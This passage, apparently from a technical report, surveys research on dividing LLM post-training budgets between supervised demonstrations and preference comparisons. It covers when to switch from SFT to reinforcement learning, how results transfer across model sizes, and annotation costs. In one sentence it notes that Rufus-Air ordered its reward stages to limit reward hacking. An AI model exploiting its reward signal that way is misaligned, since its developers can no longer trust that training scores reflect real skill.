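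The researchers used the same four skills and five splits as Raghavendra and colleagues, with budgets of up to 15,000 examples. They trained models of up to 14 billion parameters from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 families. Most runs used DPO after SFT. Another set of runs, on the Llama models, used GRPO with rewards from automatic checks or reward models.

For Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with DPO, splits within the 10% tolerance covered 55 to 75% of the range on most tasks, averaged over budgets. On a grid of five splits, that usually means three or four met it. The GRPO results fluctuated more, especially on helpfulness, but showed the same pattern. Adding four intermediate splits made little difference on the two tasks where the researchers tried it, and three repeats of the mathematics and summarisation runs gave similar curves. Most of the other results come from single runs.

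Some of this width comes from applying the tolerance to the whole score, including whatever the model could do before training. Suppose a model scores 70 untrained and 80 with the best split. A split that scores 72 is near-optimal at a 10% tolerance, although it achieves only a fifth of the possible gain. Something like this happened with Qwen2.5 7B on helpfulness, where the untrained model scored about 2.0, already within 13% of the roughly 2.3 it scored after training. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the region in that case may be wide only because no split helped much.

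Another weakness of the helpfulness scores is that they come from a reward model, whose scale usually has an arbitrary zero. Adding 10 to every score would leave the ranking of answers unchanged but make almost every split appear near-optimal. For summarisation, the researchers measured how closely a summary's wording matched a reference, whereas Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o choose the better summary. The percentages for mathematics and instruction following are easier to interpret because those scores count correct answers or instructions followed.

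Wang and colleagues also used learning rates a fifth as high as in the earlier work and, on most tasks, made one pass through the data instead of two. These choices probably kept the models closer to where they started and made the results of different splits more similar. When the researchers doubled the learning rate in a check on instruction following with the Llama models, they found the same general trends.

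The main analysis leaves out budgets below 5,000 examples, where the curves were noisy and the ranking of the splits kept changing. When the researchers included budgets from 1,000 examples up, the trends were weaker, most noticeably for instruction following. The finding that most splits work well may therefore not hold for very small budgets, so it doesn't contradict the finding that SFT alone is best with a few hundred examples.

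### A small loss of score can be a large loss of data

Where scores rise slowly with data, a team has to add a lot of examples to make up for a slightly worse split. Suppose that for any given split, the score is proportional to the tenth root of the number of examples $D$:

$$S = c(r)\,D^{1/10}$$

Here $c(r)$ depends only on the split. A split that scores 10% below the best does no better than the best split would have done with a smaller number of examples, $D'$, where

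$$\Big(\frac{D'}{D}\Big)^{1/10} = 0.9 \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{D'}{D} = 0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

A team that chose the worse split, which still counts as near-optimal, could have reached the same score with 35% of the data by using the best split.

A tenth root means that each doubling of the data raises the score by about 7%. For demonstrations alone, the power laws described earlier gave between 3% and 9.5%, depending on the task. The flatter the curve, the more examples a given loss of score represents:

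| Score proportional to | Gain per doubling | Examples wasted if 2% below the best | If 5% below | If 10% below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth root of the data | 14.9% | 10% | 23% | 41% |
| Tenth root | 7.2% | 18% | 40% | 65% |
| Twentieth root | 3.5% | 33% | 64% | 88% |

The fourfold saving in data is compatible with the wide 10% region. When 5,000 well-split examples match 20,000 badly split ones, the bad split needs four times the data to reach the same score. With a tenth-root curve, quadrupling the data raises the score by 15%, so at equal budgets the bad split would score about 13% below the good one, just outside the region. With a twentieth-root curve, it would score 7% below, inside the region.

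The loss of score is the more useful measure for a team that has already paid for its data or can't get more. The number of wasted examples is more useful for a team still deciding how much to buy, because a better split might let it reach the same score for much less money. A 10% loss of score can also matter more than it seems to, since a model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% makes 40% more mistakes.

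The formula is only a rough guide over a limited range of budgets because it assumes that the best split stays the same as the budget grows. SFT alone works better than a mix of the two when the budget is a few hundred examples, but the mix works better when it is many thousands.

### From small models to larger ones

Trying five splits on a large model is expensive, so a team would rather find a good one on a small model. Wang and colleagues measured how often this works by counting the near-optimal splits on the small model that are still near-optimal on the large one:

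$$T_\varepsilon = \frac{\big|\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon(\text{small}) \cap \mathcal{R}_\varepsilon(\text{large})\big|}{\big|\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon(\text{small})\big|}$$

If budget shares of 25%, 50% and 75% are near-optimal on the small model but only 25% and 50% are on the large one, then two thirds of the small model's near-optimal shares carry over to the large model.

The single best split did not transfer consistently to larger models, particularly in the Qwen 2.5 family. The region of splits found on the smallest model transferred much better. The researchers tested the middle of that region on models of up to 8 billion parameters, across all four tasks in the Llama and Qwen 2.5 families. It scored within 5% of the larger model's best score in 94.3% of cases and within 10% in 97.1%.

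They also compared splits taken from the small model with the simplest alternative, which is always to divide the budget equally:

| Task and model family | Tolerance | Splits from the small model that were near-optimal | Equal split near-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, Llama | 5% | 95% | 20% |
| Instruction following, Llama | 5% | 95% | 40% |
| Instruction following, Qwen 2.5 | 5% | 90% | 60% |
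| Helpfulness, Llama | 10% | 100% | 70% |
| Instruction following, Llama | 10% | 95% | 70% |
| Instruction following, Qwen 2.5 | 10% | 100% | 100% |

An equal split is usually acceptable if a team can tolerate a 10% loss, but often not if it can tolerate only 5%. The range of acceptable splits can be wide without being centred on an equal split.

Near-optimal splits transfer easily across model sizes partly because the region of such splits usually widens as models grow. Some of that widening comes from defining the region by a percentage of the best score. If a small model's best score is 30 and a large model's is 80, a 10% tolerance allows the small one to lose three points and the large one eight. When Wang and colleagues allowed every size the same loss in points, the region still widened for the Qwen models, but less so for the Llama models. In Llama mathematics it narrowed, leaving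 only one split for the 8-billion-parameter model. Near-optimal splits still transferred better than the exact best one in three of the four cases tested this way. The exception was Llama mathematics, where the best split was stable across sizes.

Comparing training methods on a small model can lead to a badly wrong choice. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained four sizes of Qwen 2.5 on GSM8K problems with one method at a time. SimPO is a variant of DPO that has no reference model and adjusts for answer length.

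| Model size, in parameters | Before training | SFT | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 19.6% | 34.0% | 34.0% | 26.1% |
| 1.5 billion | 31.2% | 54.4% | 49.1% | 38.7% |
| 3 billion | 10.7% | 18.4% | 14.4% | 6.9% |
| 7 billion | 75.8% | 76.4% | 83.9% | 85.8% |

At 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, SFT beat DPO and SimPO came last, but at 7 billion the order reversed. A team that tested only the 3-billion-parameter model would have spent its budget on SFT data, which added less than a point at 7 billion.

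Li trained all the weights of the smaller models but trained the largest with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. To check whether this caused the reversal, Li repeated the 3-billion-parameter runs with LoRA. SFT scored 18.0%, DPO 16.0% and SimPO 6.9%, the same order as before. LoRA is therefore an unlikely explanation, though Li lacked the resources to train all the weights at 7 billion parameters.

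Answer format explains much of the reversal. An answer counts as correct in the table only if it follows the expected layout. The 3-billion-parameter model's score before training looks so poor for this reason: it solved 10.7% of the problems under strict marking but 62.9% under more lenient marking. At 7 billion parameters, lenient marking would raise the SFT score by 3.9 points, to about 80.3%, and lower the SimPO score by 4.9 points, to about 80.9%, shrinking the gap from more than nine points to less than one. SimPO seems to have improved how the larger model presents its answers, with little sign that it improved the model's mathematics.

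The differences were also confined to the task the models had trained on. At 1.5 billion parameters, the best and worst of five methods were 19.3 points apart on GSM8K but only 0.54 points apart on MATH, the set of harder competition problems.

These results don't refute the evidence that near-optimal regions transfer. Li applied each method separately to models already trained as assistants, while Wang and colleagues started with pretrained models and mostly compared mixtures of SFT and another method. The starting point matters because assistant models are already past the cold start. DPO alone raised the 7-billion-parameter assistant's score by eight points, but it had barely helped base models with mathematics. A team that starts from an existing assistant may therefore need few or no additional demonstrations. Li's study covers one model family and uses comparisons generated by the models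 themselves, so the model size at which the methods' ranking changes could differ for other model families or comparison data.

### When a demonstration costs more than a comparison

The same division of money buys a different mixture of examples when prices change. If a demonstration costs $\rho$ times as much as a comparison and SFT gets a share $r$ of the money, then demonstrations make up this share of the examples:

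$$\frac{r}{r + \rho\,(1-r)}$$

If a team can afford 10,000 comparisons and splits its budget equally between demonstrations and comparisons, it gets 5,000 of each when they cost the same. If a demonstration costs ten times as much as a comparison, it gets 500 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons.

| Cost of a demonstration, in comparisons | Demonstrations as a share of examples, with 25% of the money on SFT | With 50% | With 75% |
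|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40% | 67% | 86% |
| 1 | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| 2 | 14% | 33% | 60% |
| 5 | 6% | 17% | 38% |
| 10 | 3% | 9% | 23% |

Wang and colleagues tested cost ratios of 1, 2, 5 and 10 with the Llama models on mathematics and summarisation. They left out budgets with no demonstrations, which had consistently done worse. The split generally mattered less as demonstrations became more expensive, because a wider range of splits performed close to the best.

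The table suggests why. At a ratio of 10, all three mixed splits contain far more comparisons than demonstrations. They resemble the mixture that Raghavendra and colleagues found effective, a fairly small set of demonstrations followed by a larger set of comparisons. At a ratio of 0.5, demonstrations make up 40% of the examples even when only a quarter of the money goes to SFT, and they make up most of the examples in the other mixed splits.

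Wang and colleagues also tested the 0.5 ratio, because DPO uses two to three times as much computing time per example as SFT, and a team might budget by computing time. On mathematics, the region of acceptable splits shrank to a single split for the 1-billion-parameter model, even at a 10% tolerance. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it covered a quarter of the range. Performance is therefore most sensitive to the split when each comparison uses more of the budget than an SFT example.

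Raghavendra and colleagues tested price ratios between demonstrations and comparisons from 10 to one fifth, using Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics and instruction following. At most ratios, putting more money into comparisons after some initial SFT worked better. Spending heavily on demonstrations was worthwhile only when the budget was small or demonstrations were much cheaper than comparisons.

How far the best split should move depends on how the two kinds of data work together. One simple possibility is that the score is proportional to $d^a p^b$, for $d$ demonstrations and $p$ comparisons. With a total budget of $B$, a comparison costing one unit and a demonstration costing $\rho$, the team should maximise

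$$a\log\frac{rB}{\rho} + b\log\big((1-r)B\big)$$

The price $\rho$ only subtracts a constant, so it doesn't affect the best $r$, which is $a/(a+b)$. If SFT should get a quarter of the money when prices are equal, it should still get a quarter when demonstrations cost ten times as much, although that money then buys only a tenth as many demonstrations.

If the two kinds of data can replace each other more easily than this formula allows, the team should move money toward whichever has become cheaper. But if the model needs a certain number of demonstrations before comparisons can help (a cold start), the team has to buy that many whatever they cost. The table shows both cases for a budget that could buy 10,000 comparisons, with 1,000 demonstrations as an illustrative minimum.

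| Cost of a demonstration, in comparisons | Demonstrations bought with a quarter of the money | Share of the money needed for 1,000 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,500 | 10% |
| 2 | 1,250 | 20% |
| 5 | 500 | 50% |
| 10 | 250 | 100% |

When demonstrations cost much more than preference comparisons, the minimum number of demonstrations needed matters more than the exact split. If a demonstration costs ten times as much as a comparison, a team would gain a lot by finding out whether 100 or 200 demonstrations are enough, or by starting from a model that has already been through supervised fine-tuning.

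### Conditions the experiments did not cover

Both allocation studies trained each model for a single skill and tested it on that skill. A general assistant has to handle requests unlike its training data, so the best split for it may be different. Biology experiments by Fesser and colleagues give some idea of how. In one task, a 1.7-billion-parameter model had to work out how a genetic variant leads to a disease. More passes of SFT raised its accuracy on familiar molecular networks from about 68% to 90%. On networks outside the training data, accuracy peaked at around 73% after two to four passes, then fell back to about 68% by the 32nd.

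Reinforcement learning after SFT improved accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar cases, with the largest gains on unfamiliar ones. A split with a lot of SFT can therefore look near-optimal on a test that matches the training data and do worse on other tests. But repeating passes over the same demonstrations differs from adding new ones. When Fesser and colleagues added new protein examples and trained for a single pass, performance on unfamiliar species rose and then levelled off without falling.

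Both allocation studies also used LoRA to make so many runs feasible. Li's check at 3 billion parameters suggests that LoRA doesn't change which method wins when each is used alone, but the check didn't include SFT followed by DPO. Fesser and colleagues got their best results by giving SFT and reinforcement learning different amounts of trainable capacity. LoRA settings could therefore also change the best split.

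Different splits have not been tested with larger budgets or larger models. Tülu 3 used nearly a million demonstrations, spread over many skills. Even without its preference data, that is almost 50 times the largest total budget in either study. The largest model in the two studies had 14 billion parameters, and Wang and colleagues tested it only on mathematics and instruction following.

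## Does the score after supervised fine-tuning show when to stop?

The budget experiments scored each model after its last stage of training. In practice, different groups often run SFT and the stage after it, and the SFT group judges its model by the score at the end of SFT. That score doesn't measure how much the next stage can add. A group that keeps training on demonstrations as long as the score rises can therefore end up with a worse final model than if it had stopped earlier.

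### Why equal scores can lead to different results

Suppose two models each solve 50% of attempts at a set of problems. Model A solves every problem on half of its attempts. Model B solves half of the problems every time and never solves the others. GRPO needs mixed groups of attempts, with both successes and failures. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that a group of $G$ attempts is mixed is

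$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

With groups of eight, 99% of Model A's groups are mixed and none of Model B's are. Reinforcement learning can improve Model A on almost every problem but can't improve Model B at all, even though the two started with the same score.

Too much SFT can push a model toward the second case. The SFT loss keeps falling as the model puts more probability on the demonstrated answers, so with enough repetition the model writes nearly the same thing every time. *When RL Fails after SFT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this by training EvoLM-4B, a small research model, on mathematics demonstrations for different lengths of time and testing it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Entropy here is the model's average uncertainty about the next token.

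| Amount of SFT | Entropy | Score with one attempt | Score with several attempts, at least one correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little | 0.281 | 9.7% | 23.4% |
| Two passes | 0.184 | 15.2% | 30.5% |
| 32 passes | 0.024 | 15.8% | 27.0% |

If every token were a choice between two options, an entropy of 0.184 would mean a split of about 95.5% to 4.5%, and 0.024 a split of about 99.6% to 0.4%. Sixteen times as much training raised the first-attempt score by 0.6 points, or three problems out of 500, but the model solved fewer problems when given several attempts. It also improved much less in reinforcement learning, both on tasks like those in its training data and on unfamiliar ones.

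Liu and colleagues partly reversed the damage by averaging the overtrained model's weights with the base model's and resetting the neurons most responsible for its overconfidence. Reinforcement learning then worked better.

### When to switch in mathematics

The most detailed test of when to switch is by Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning*. They divide the final result into two parts. For an amount $x$ of SFT,

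$$A(x) = P_{\text{SFT}}(x) + L(x)$$

$A$ is the highest score that reinforcement learning can eventually reach, $P_{\text{SFT}}$ is the score after SFT, and $L$ is the most that reinforcement learning can add. More SFT is worthwhile as long as $P_{\text{SFT}}$ rises by more than $L$ falls. Measuring $A$ directly would require unlimited training, so the researchers estimated it by fitting an S-shaped curve to the scores during reinforcement learning and finding the level at which the curve flattens.

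One study trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on five sets of worked solutions written by DeepSeek R1. One set had 1,000 solutions, three had 102,000 each (easy, hard and mixed), and the largest had 889,000. The study divided supervised fine-tuning into four phases according to the loss on 199 held-out solutions, then started reinforcement learning from different points in the fine-tuning.

| Phase of SFT | Held-out loss | Result of switching then |
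|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | Still more than 2% above its minimum | Consistently too early |
| Stable | Within 2% of its minimum | Best for four of the five datasets |
| Mild overfitting | Rising, 2% to 10% above its minimum | Best for the easy dataset |
| Severe overfitting | At least 10% above its minimum | Final score fell sharply on the easy dataset |

With the largest dataset, switching early from SFT to reinforcement learning gave an estimated ceiling of 80.7 points on six mathematics benchmarks. Switching in the stable phase, after ten times as much SFT computation, gave 84.0. The later switch also led to a higher score on the science questions in GPQA Diamond, 57.0 against 51.0. However, that model had already scored 57.0 before reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning added nothing on that test.

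The ceilings for Qwen are extrapolations, but actual scores from Llama 3.2 3B after up to 200 steps of reinforcement learning follow the same pattern. The best score was 70.4 after a switch in the stable phase and 65.5 after a switch in the adaptive phase. A team can recognise the minimum loss only after training past it, so it has to save earlier versions of the model to go back to.

### Stopping while the answers still vary

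Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2026), in *Getting Your LLMs Ready for Reinforcement Learning with Lightweight SFT*, recommend using the variety of the model's answers to decide when to stop SFT. They found that the version with the best score after SFT often wasn't the best starting point for reinforcement learning, because the model had drifted too far from its original range of answers. This problem, which they call distributional forgetting, arose even before the usual signs of overfitting appeared.

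The researchers measured variety by entropy and by self-BLEU, which is high when a model's answers are worded alike. Versions taken when variety peaked gave better results after reinforcement learning than versions chosen by score. The researchers also changed the SFT loss so that a token counts for less once the model is confident about it, and this improved the final results further. According to Machine Heart's *SFT Scores Don't Predict RL Potential*, they tested the method on mathematics with three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters.

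Variety is a poor guide on its own, because reinforcement learning needs some of the answers to be correct, and a model can vary its answers without getting any of them right. In the EvoLM results, the undertrained model had the highest entropy of the three but solved the fewest problems when given several attempts at each.

The advice to stop before overfitting also seems to conflict with the advice to train until the held-out loss levels off, but the two groups started from different kinds of model. Two of the three models that Li and colleagues used had already been through instruction training and the third specialised in mathematics, so SFT could improve them less and harm them more. Ding and colleagues started from general base models, and suggest that this is why long SFT improved their results on unfamiliar tasks when other researchers had found it harmful. The amount of data matters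 too, because longer training on a small set soon repeats the same answers, while a set of 889,000 keeps supplying new ones.

### Predicting the final result

*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025), by a team mostly at Meta, is the broadest test of whether the score after SFT predicts the final score. The team trained hundreds of models of up to 12 billion parameters with SFT and then GRPO, using more than a million hours of processor time. For Llama 3 8B, the score after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in the final score on seven mathematics benchmarks.

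The score after SFT was especially misleading in two cases. Eight passes through the same data gave a better score than two, but a worse one after reinforcement learning. Training on the shortest solutions also raised the score quickly, probably because they resembled what the model already wrote, but the model then gained less from reinforcement learning. Some repetition still helped. In most experiments, two passes through half of the examples beat one pass through all of them, both before and after reinforcement learning.

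With Qwen3-4B, using more demonstrations raised the score after SFT substantially but left the score at the end of training about the same. The score after SFT therefore overstated the return on those demonstrations.

Kang and colleagues tried two other predictors, the loss on held-out demonstrations and pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts at a problem is correct. To estimate this chance for any $k$, they sampled a larger number of answers, $n$, and counted the correct ones, $c$:

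$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ answers drawn from the $n$ are all wrong. If two of eight answers are correct, pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or 79%. The table gives the correlation between each predictor's ranking of the models and their final ranking, where 1 means identical rankings.

| What varied in SFT | Model | Score after SFT | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
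|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and passes | Llama 3 8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Number of examples and passes | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Which examples | Llama 3 8B | 0.69 | not comparable | 0.94 |
| Which examples | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.70 | not comparable | 0.98 |

The SFT score is useful, but it is least reliable for close choices between well-trained models. Held-out loss can't be used to compare datasets if each has its own held-out examples, because one set may be easier to predict than another. Ding and colleagues avoided this by testing every model on the same 199 solutions, all from the teacher that wrote the training data. They found a correlation of −0.92 between the lowest held-out loss and the final ceiling. A team that mixes data from several teachers would have trouble finding such a neutral test set.

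Kopiczko and colleagues found heavy repetition very effective, but it also raised held-out loss, so it may leave a model poorly prepared for reinforcement learning.

A team can also prepare for the next stage by choosing more varied demonstrations. In *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, Zhang, Wu and Li (2026) selected two sets of equal size from one pool of correct solutions. A simple program labelled the steps in each solution and recorded their frequency, position and order. The researchers then filled one set with solutions whose patterns varied widely and the other with solutions whose patterns were similar.

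After identical reinforcement learning on puzzles, the Olmo 3 7B model first fine-tuned on varied solutions scored 16.9 points higher in pass@8 on kinds of puzzle that SFT hadn't covered than the model fine-tuned on uniform solutions. It solved 1,133 problems that the other model missed, compared with 53 the other way around. These are single runs, and the uniform set was deliberately made more uniform than usual, so the advantage over an ordinary selection would be smaller. On three public datasets, varied selection still beat random selection on average.

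In a separate check on mathematics before reinforcement learning, the model trained on varied solutions was slightly less accurate than the other model. But it had both successes and failures in its eight attempts at each of 35 problems, out of 64, compared with 30 for the other model. The difference of five problems could be due to chance, though it is in the direction the formula for mixed groups predicts.

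### A thousand demonstrations or nine million

Researchers also disagree about how large the SFT set should be. In *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects in Pre- and Post-Training*, Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni (2026) argue for a small set of examples that are hard for the pretrained model, followed by reinforcement learning on a large set of problems that aren't too hard.

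Their argument uses a much simplified transformer that sees pairs of inputs and outputs and has to work out the linear rule connecting them. Pretraining has taught it to handle some directions in the space of inputs and not others. After SFT, its weights are

$$V_* = -\eta\,\Omega\Phi^{\dagger} - \Gamma_0^{-1}\,(I - \Phi\Phi^{\dagger})$$

$\Phi$ comes from the SFT examples, and $\Phi\Phi^{\dagger}$ picks out the directions those examples cover. In those directions, the first term replaces what the model learned in pretraining. Everywhere else, the second term keeps the pretrained weights, $-\Gamma_0^{-1}$. ($\Omega$ holds the correct rules, and $\eta$ sets how quickly the demonstrated steps approach them.)

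Training on hard examples fills the gaps left by pretraining without changing what the model already does well. But if the examples also slightly involve directions the model already handles, a large enough set will cover those too and replace good weights with worse ones. The harm therefore depends on what the extra examples contain. The theory also treats reinforcement learning as a correction to the final answer, with no sampling of different attempts, so it can't represent the loss of variety that caused problems in the experiments.

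Amazon took the opposite approach with *Rufus-Air*, an openly documented recipe for a 106-billion-parameter base model. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used 9.01 million demonstrations from 17 public datasets and write that SFT is "not merely a warm-up". They wanted the model to be competent at many tasks before reinforcement learning, which could then refine its skills instead of building basic ones.

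The number of tasks explains part of the difference. About 4.1 million of the Rufus-Air demonstrations train the model to act as an agent, and only 1.15 million are about mathematics. That is not far from the 889,000 in the largest set that Ding and colleagues used for mathematics alone.

The base model matters as well. With 1,000 demonstrations, Qwen2.5-7B scored 74.1 after SFT, only about three points less than with 889,000. Llama 3.2 3B needed far more data:

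| Demonstrations for Llama 3.2 3B | Lowest held-out loss | Score after SFT | Best score after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 24.2 | 25.0 |
| 102,000 easy | 0.59 | 52.4 | 53.9 |
| 102,000 hard | 0.50 | 55.6 | 56.4 |
| 889,000 | 0.44 | 67.7 | 70.4 |

The score after SFT ranks these four datasets correctly, so it can be good enough when the differences are this large. The two base models differ in both size and pretraining, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues present some evidence in *RL Excursions during Pre-training* that pretraining matters more. They applied reinforcement learning directly to a model at different points in its pretraining, and the results often matched those of SFT followed by reinforcement learning, even quite early in pretraining. On harder problems, the mix of pretraining data made more difference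 than the size of the model.

Even for Qwen, the small set had a drawback that the score after SFT didn't show. Reinforcement learning could add about 4.9 points on average after SFT on 1,000 examples, but 7.3 after SFT on 889,000. The gain didn't rise steadily with the number of examples, since reinforcement learning could add only 3.6 points after SFT on the mixed set of 102,000.

Finally, the price of the data depends on its source. Models wrote the mathematics solutions, and Rufus-Air used datasets that anyone can download. A few extra points may justify training on hundreds of thousands of free demonstrations, but not paying experts to write the same number.

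This doesn't prove that Rufus-Air needed nine million examples. Its scores on mathematics, science and instruction following levelled off within the first pass through the data, while the training loss kept falling for three passes. Chang and colleagues therefore started reinforcement learning from a version saved after about 1.6 passes. The tests didn't cover agent tasks, so the agent demonstrations may have kept helping after those scores levelled off. The team also says that some of its conclusions come from experience, not controlled comparisons.

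### Does SFT only memorise?

Some researchers prefer short SFT because they believe that "RL generalizes, SFT memorizes", meaning that only reinforcement learning improves a model on tasks unlike its training data. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point out that earlier comparisons gave SFT much less data than reinforcement learning, which might use eight answers to each problem while SFT used one.

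They trained Qwen2.5-7B on the same mathematics problems with each method and tested the resulting models on 12 kinds of reasoning outside mathematics. Reinforcement learning raised the average score on these tests from 33.8 to 43.8. They then built SFT datasets that matched different parts of the data used in reinforcement learning.

| What the SFT data matched | Examples | General reasoning after SFT |
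|---|---|---|
| All problems, with one correct answer each | About 15,000 | Well below reinforcement learning |
| Only the problems solved during reinforcement learning | About 10,000 | Better, but still below |
| The number of correct answers to each problem | About 39,000 | Slightly below |
| The total number of answers, right and wrong | About 138,000 | About equal |

The source of the answers mattered too. In the small datasets, the best mix took 70% of its answers from a copy of the model already trained with reinforcement learning and 30% from the stronger Qwen3-14B. In the largest datasets, the best mix was 90% to 10%, and it generalised better than reinforcement learning did.

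The researchers think that larger datasets help because they include rare ways of solving a problem. They had a model label the methods in each answer and found 138 methods in all. Larger datasets covered more of the rare methods, and the models trained on them used those methods to solve more of the unfamiliar questions. This fits the finding that the puzzle models did better when their training solutions were chosen for variety.

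These results still depend on reinforcement learning, because most answers in the best mixtures came from a model already trained with it, and SFT was passing on what that training had found. Some of the original gap also seems to come from answer format. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with ten options, the model scored 45.7% after reinforcement learning and 1.1% after SFT on Qwen3-14B's answers. Guessing would score about 10%, so the SFT model must usually have failed to give an answer that the marking program could read. This test accounts for 3.7 points of the difference between the two models' averages.

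### Where verifiable rewards have replaced comparisons

Much of the training that once used preference comparisons now uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. After SFT, Rufus-Air goes through seven stages of reinforcement learning, in this order: reasoning, coding, instruction following, general agent tasks, coding agent tasks, search and RLHF. The table shows one result from each stage except search.

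| Stage | What supplies the reward | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Automatic checks of the answer | GPQA Diamond | 68.2% | 73.5% |
| Coding | Running the code on tests | LiveCodeBench | 68.6% | 75.9% |
| Instruction following | Programs and a model judge | IFBench | 63.8% | 77.8% |
| General agent | Rule-based checks | Tau2-Bench, retail | 74.0% | 83.8% |
| Coding agent | Running the code on tests | SWE-bench Verified | 65.6% | 67.8% |
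| RLHF | A judge's preferences | Arena-Hard creative writing | 38.6% | 53.0% |

Chang and colleagues put the most reliable rewards first and the easiest to exploit last, which leaves less time for reward hacking. Instruction following comes early, even though a model judges it, because the model being trained was already fairly good at it and had little room to exploit the judge.

In coding, reinforcement learning raised the chance of solving a problem in one attempt by 7.3 points, but raised the chance of solving it in eight attempts by only 2.3. It mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve, which is also why pass@64 is a good predictor.

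The biggest change from older recipes is in instruction following. For InstructGPT, people had to judge which answer followed a request better. Rufus-Air's training includes 14,000 prompts with requirements that a short program can check, such as "answer in exactly three paragraphs". Another 13,000 conversations include requirements that need judgement, such as not recommending shellfish dishes to a user who mentioned an allergy several turns earlier. For these, a model judge checks the answer against a written list.

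IQuest Research's *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes a recipe for a 320-billion-parameter model that operates a computer through its command line. SFT teaches the model the basics, and reinforcement learning then rewards it for how well it completes whole tasks. This produces several specialist models. In the last stage, a single model trains on its own answers with all the specialists as teachers. The outline has no separate preference-tuning stage.

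Preferences are still useful before reinforcement learning, as when DPO gave Olmo 3 a better start, and for qualities that no program can check. Rufus-Air uses them last, for open-ended answers. Its team commissioned no new human annotation for any stage, so any human preferences in the recipe come indirectly, through public data and the models that act as judges. Creative writing remains one of Rufus-Air's weaker areas. Even after RLHF, its win rate was 53.0%, below the 60.3% of GLM-4.5-Air, the assistant that the base model's developers trained.

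## How can a team tell when to move its spending?

A team should move its spending from demonstrations to comparisons once an extra dollar spent on comparisons would improve the finished model more than one spent on demonstrations. To judge this, it needs to know the full cost of each kind of data and how much another batch of each would improve the model. Published prices help, but most cover only the time an annotator spends on one example.

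### Published prices

Both studies of budget splits use the same cost figures for ordinary annotators. According to Raghavendra and colleagues, Kiela and colleagues estimated in 2021 that a human demonstration cost $0.50 to $1.00, and Lee and colleagues reported in 2024 paying $0.67 per comparison for Google Cloud's annotation service. A demonstration therefore cost 0.75 to 1.5 times as much as a comparison, though the two prices come from different sources three years apart. In February 2025, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o do both jobs on mathematics problems, at a cost of $0.0023 per demonstration and $0.0011 per comparison.

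Later figures for non-specialist work are in a similar range. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) puts a human comparison at $1.30, and one that a model both wrote and judged at $0.01 to $0.02. For *OpenCUA* (2025), a project on agents that operate a computer, people recorded 22,000 demonstrations for about $20,000, or $0.91 each. Having a model write out the reasoning behind the actions added $0.60 per demonstration. But model labels aren't always cheap. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) estimates at most $0.0025 per example for a model running on the researchers' own hardware, but about $0.36 for GPT-5.2 Pro. Three crowd workers together cost £0.41 per example.

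Experts cost far more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) cites Bloomberg for advertised rates of up to $400 an hour for attorneys, $170 for condensed matter physicists and up to $120 for software engineers. Mercor, a company that recruits experts for AI developers, gave its average rate as $86 an hour in January, according to Fortune (2026). In AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, a job board compares the median rate that each recruiting platform advertised on 4 December 2026:

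| Field | Lowest-paying platform | Highest-paying platform |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $37 an hour | $180 an hour |
| Law | $20 | $141 |
| Finance and accounting | $18 | $180 |
| Software and IT | $30 | $110 |

Some of the spread comes from hiring in different countries. *LexPilot* (2026) paid $15 an hour in China for reviewers with master's degrees in law, and *KoBLEX* (2025) paid legal experts in South Korea the equivalent of about $30.

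The price of an example is the hourly rate multiplied by the time the example takes. The two *LexPilot* experts each reviewed 800 short legal enquiries in 15 hours, or about one a minute. They also spent seven hours each writing 72 new ones, which is about six minutes per enquiry if each expert wrote 72, or 12 if they wrote 72 between them. Writing therefore took five to ten times as long as judging. However, the experts were only judging whether an enquiry was complete, and comparing two long answers would take longer. Harder examples can take an hour or more. Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, assume $100 for each expert-made training example, which is a round number, not a measured price.

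### What the unit price leaves out

Some of the work a team pays for turns out to be unusable. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowd workers who judged whether "they" meant one person or several cost $40.98 per 100 examples. The researchers had to pay all the workers but used only some workers' answers, which raised the price to $93.33 per 100 usable examples. Local students cost more per 100 examples, at $68.75, but less per 100 usable examples.

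Training annotators can cost more than the annotation itself. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026), a project on detailed video captions, new annotators typically needed one and a half to three months of paid training to reach 90% accuracy, and this training was the project's largest cost. Reviewers earned $15 for checking an accurate set of captions and up to $35 for checking a poor one.

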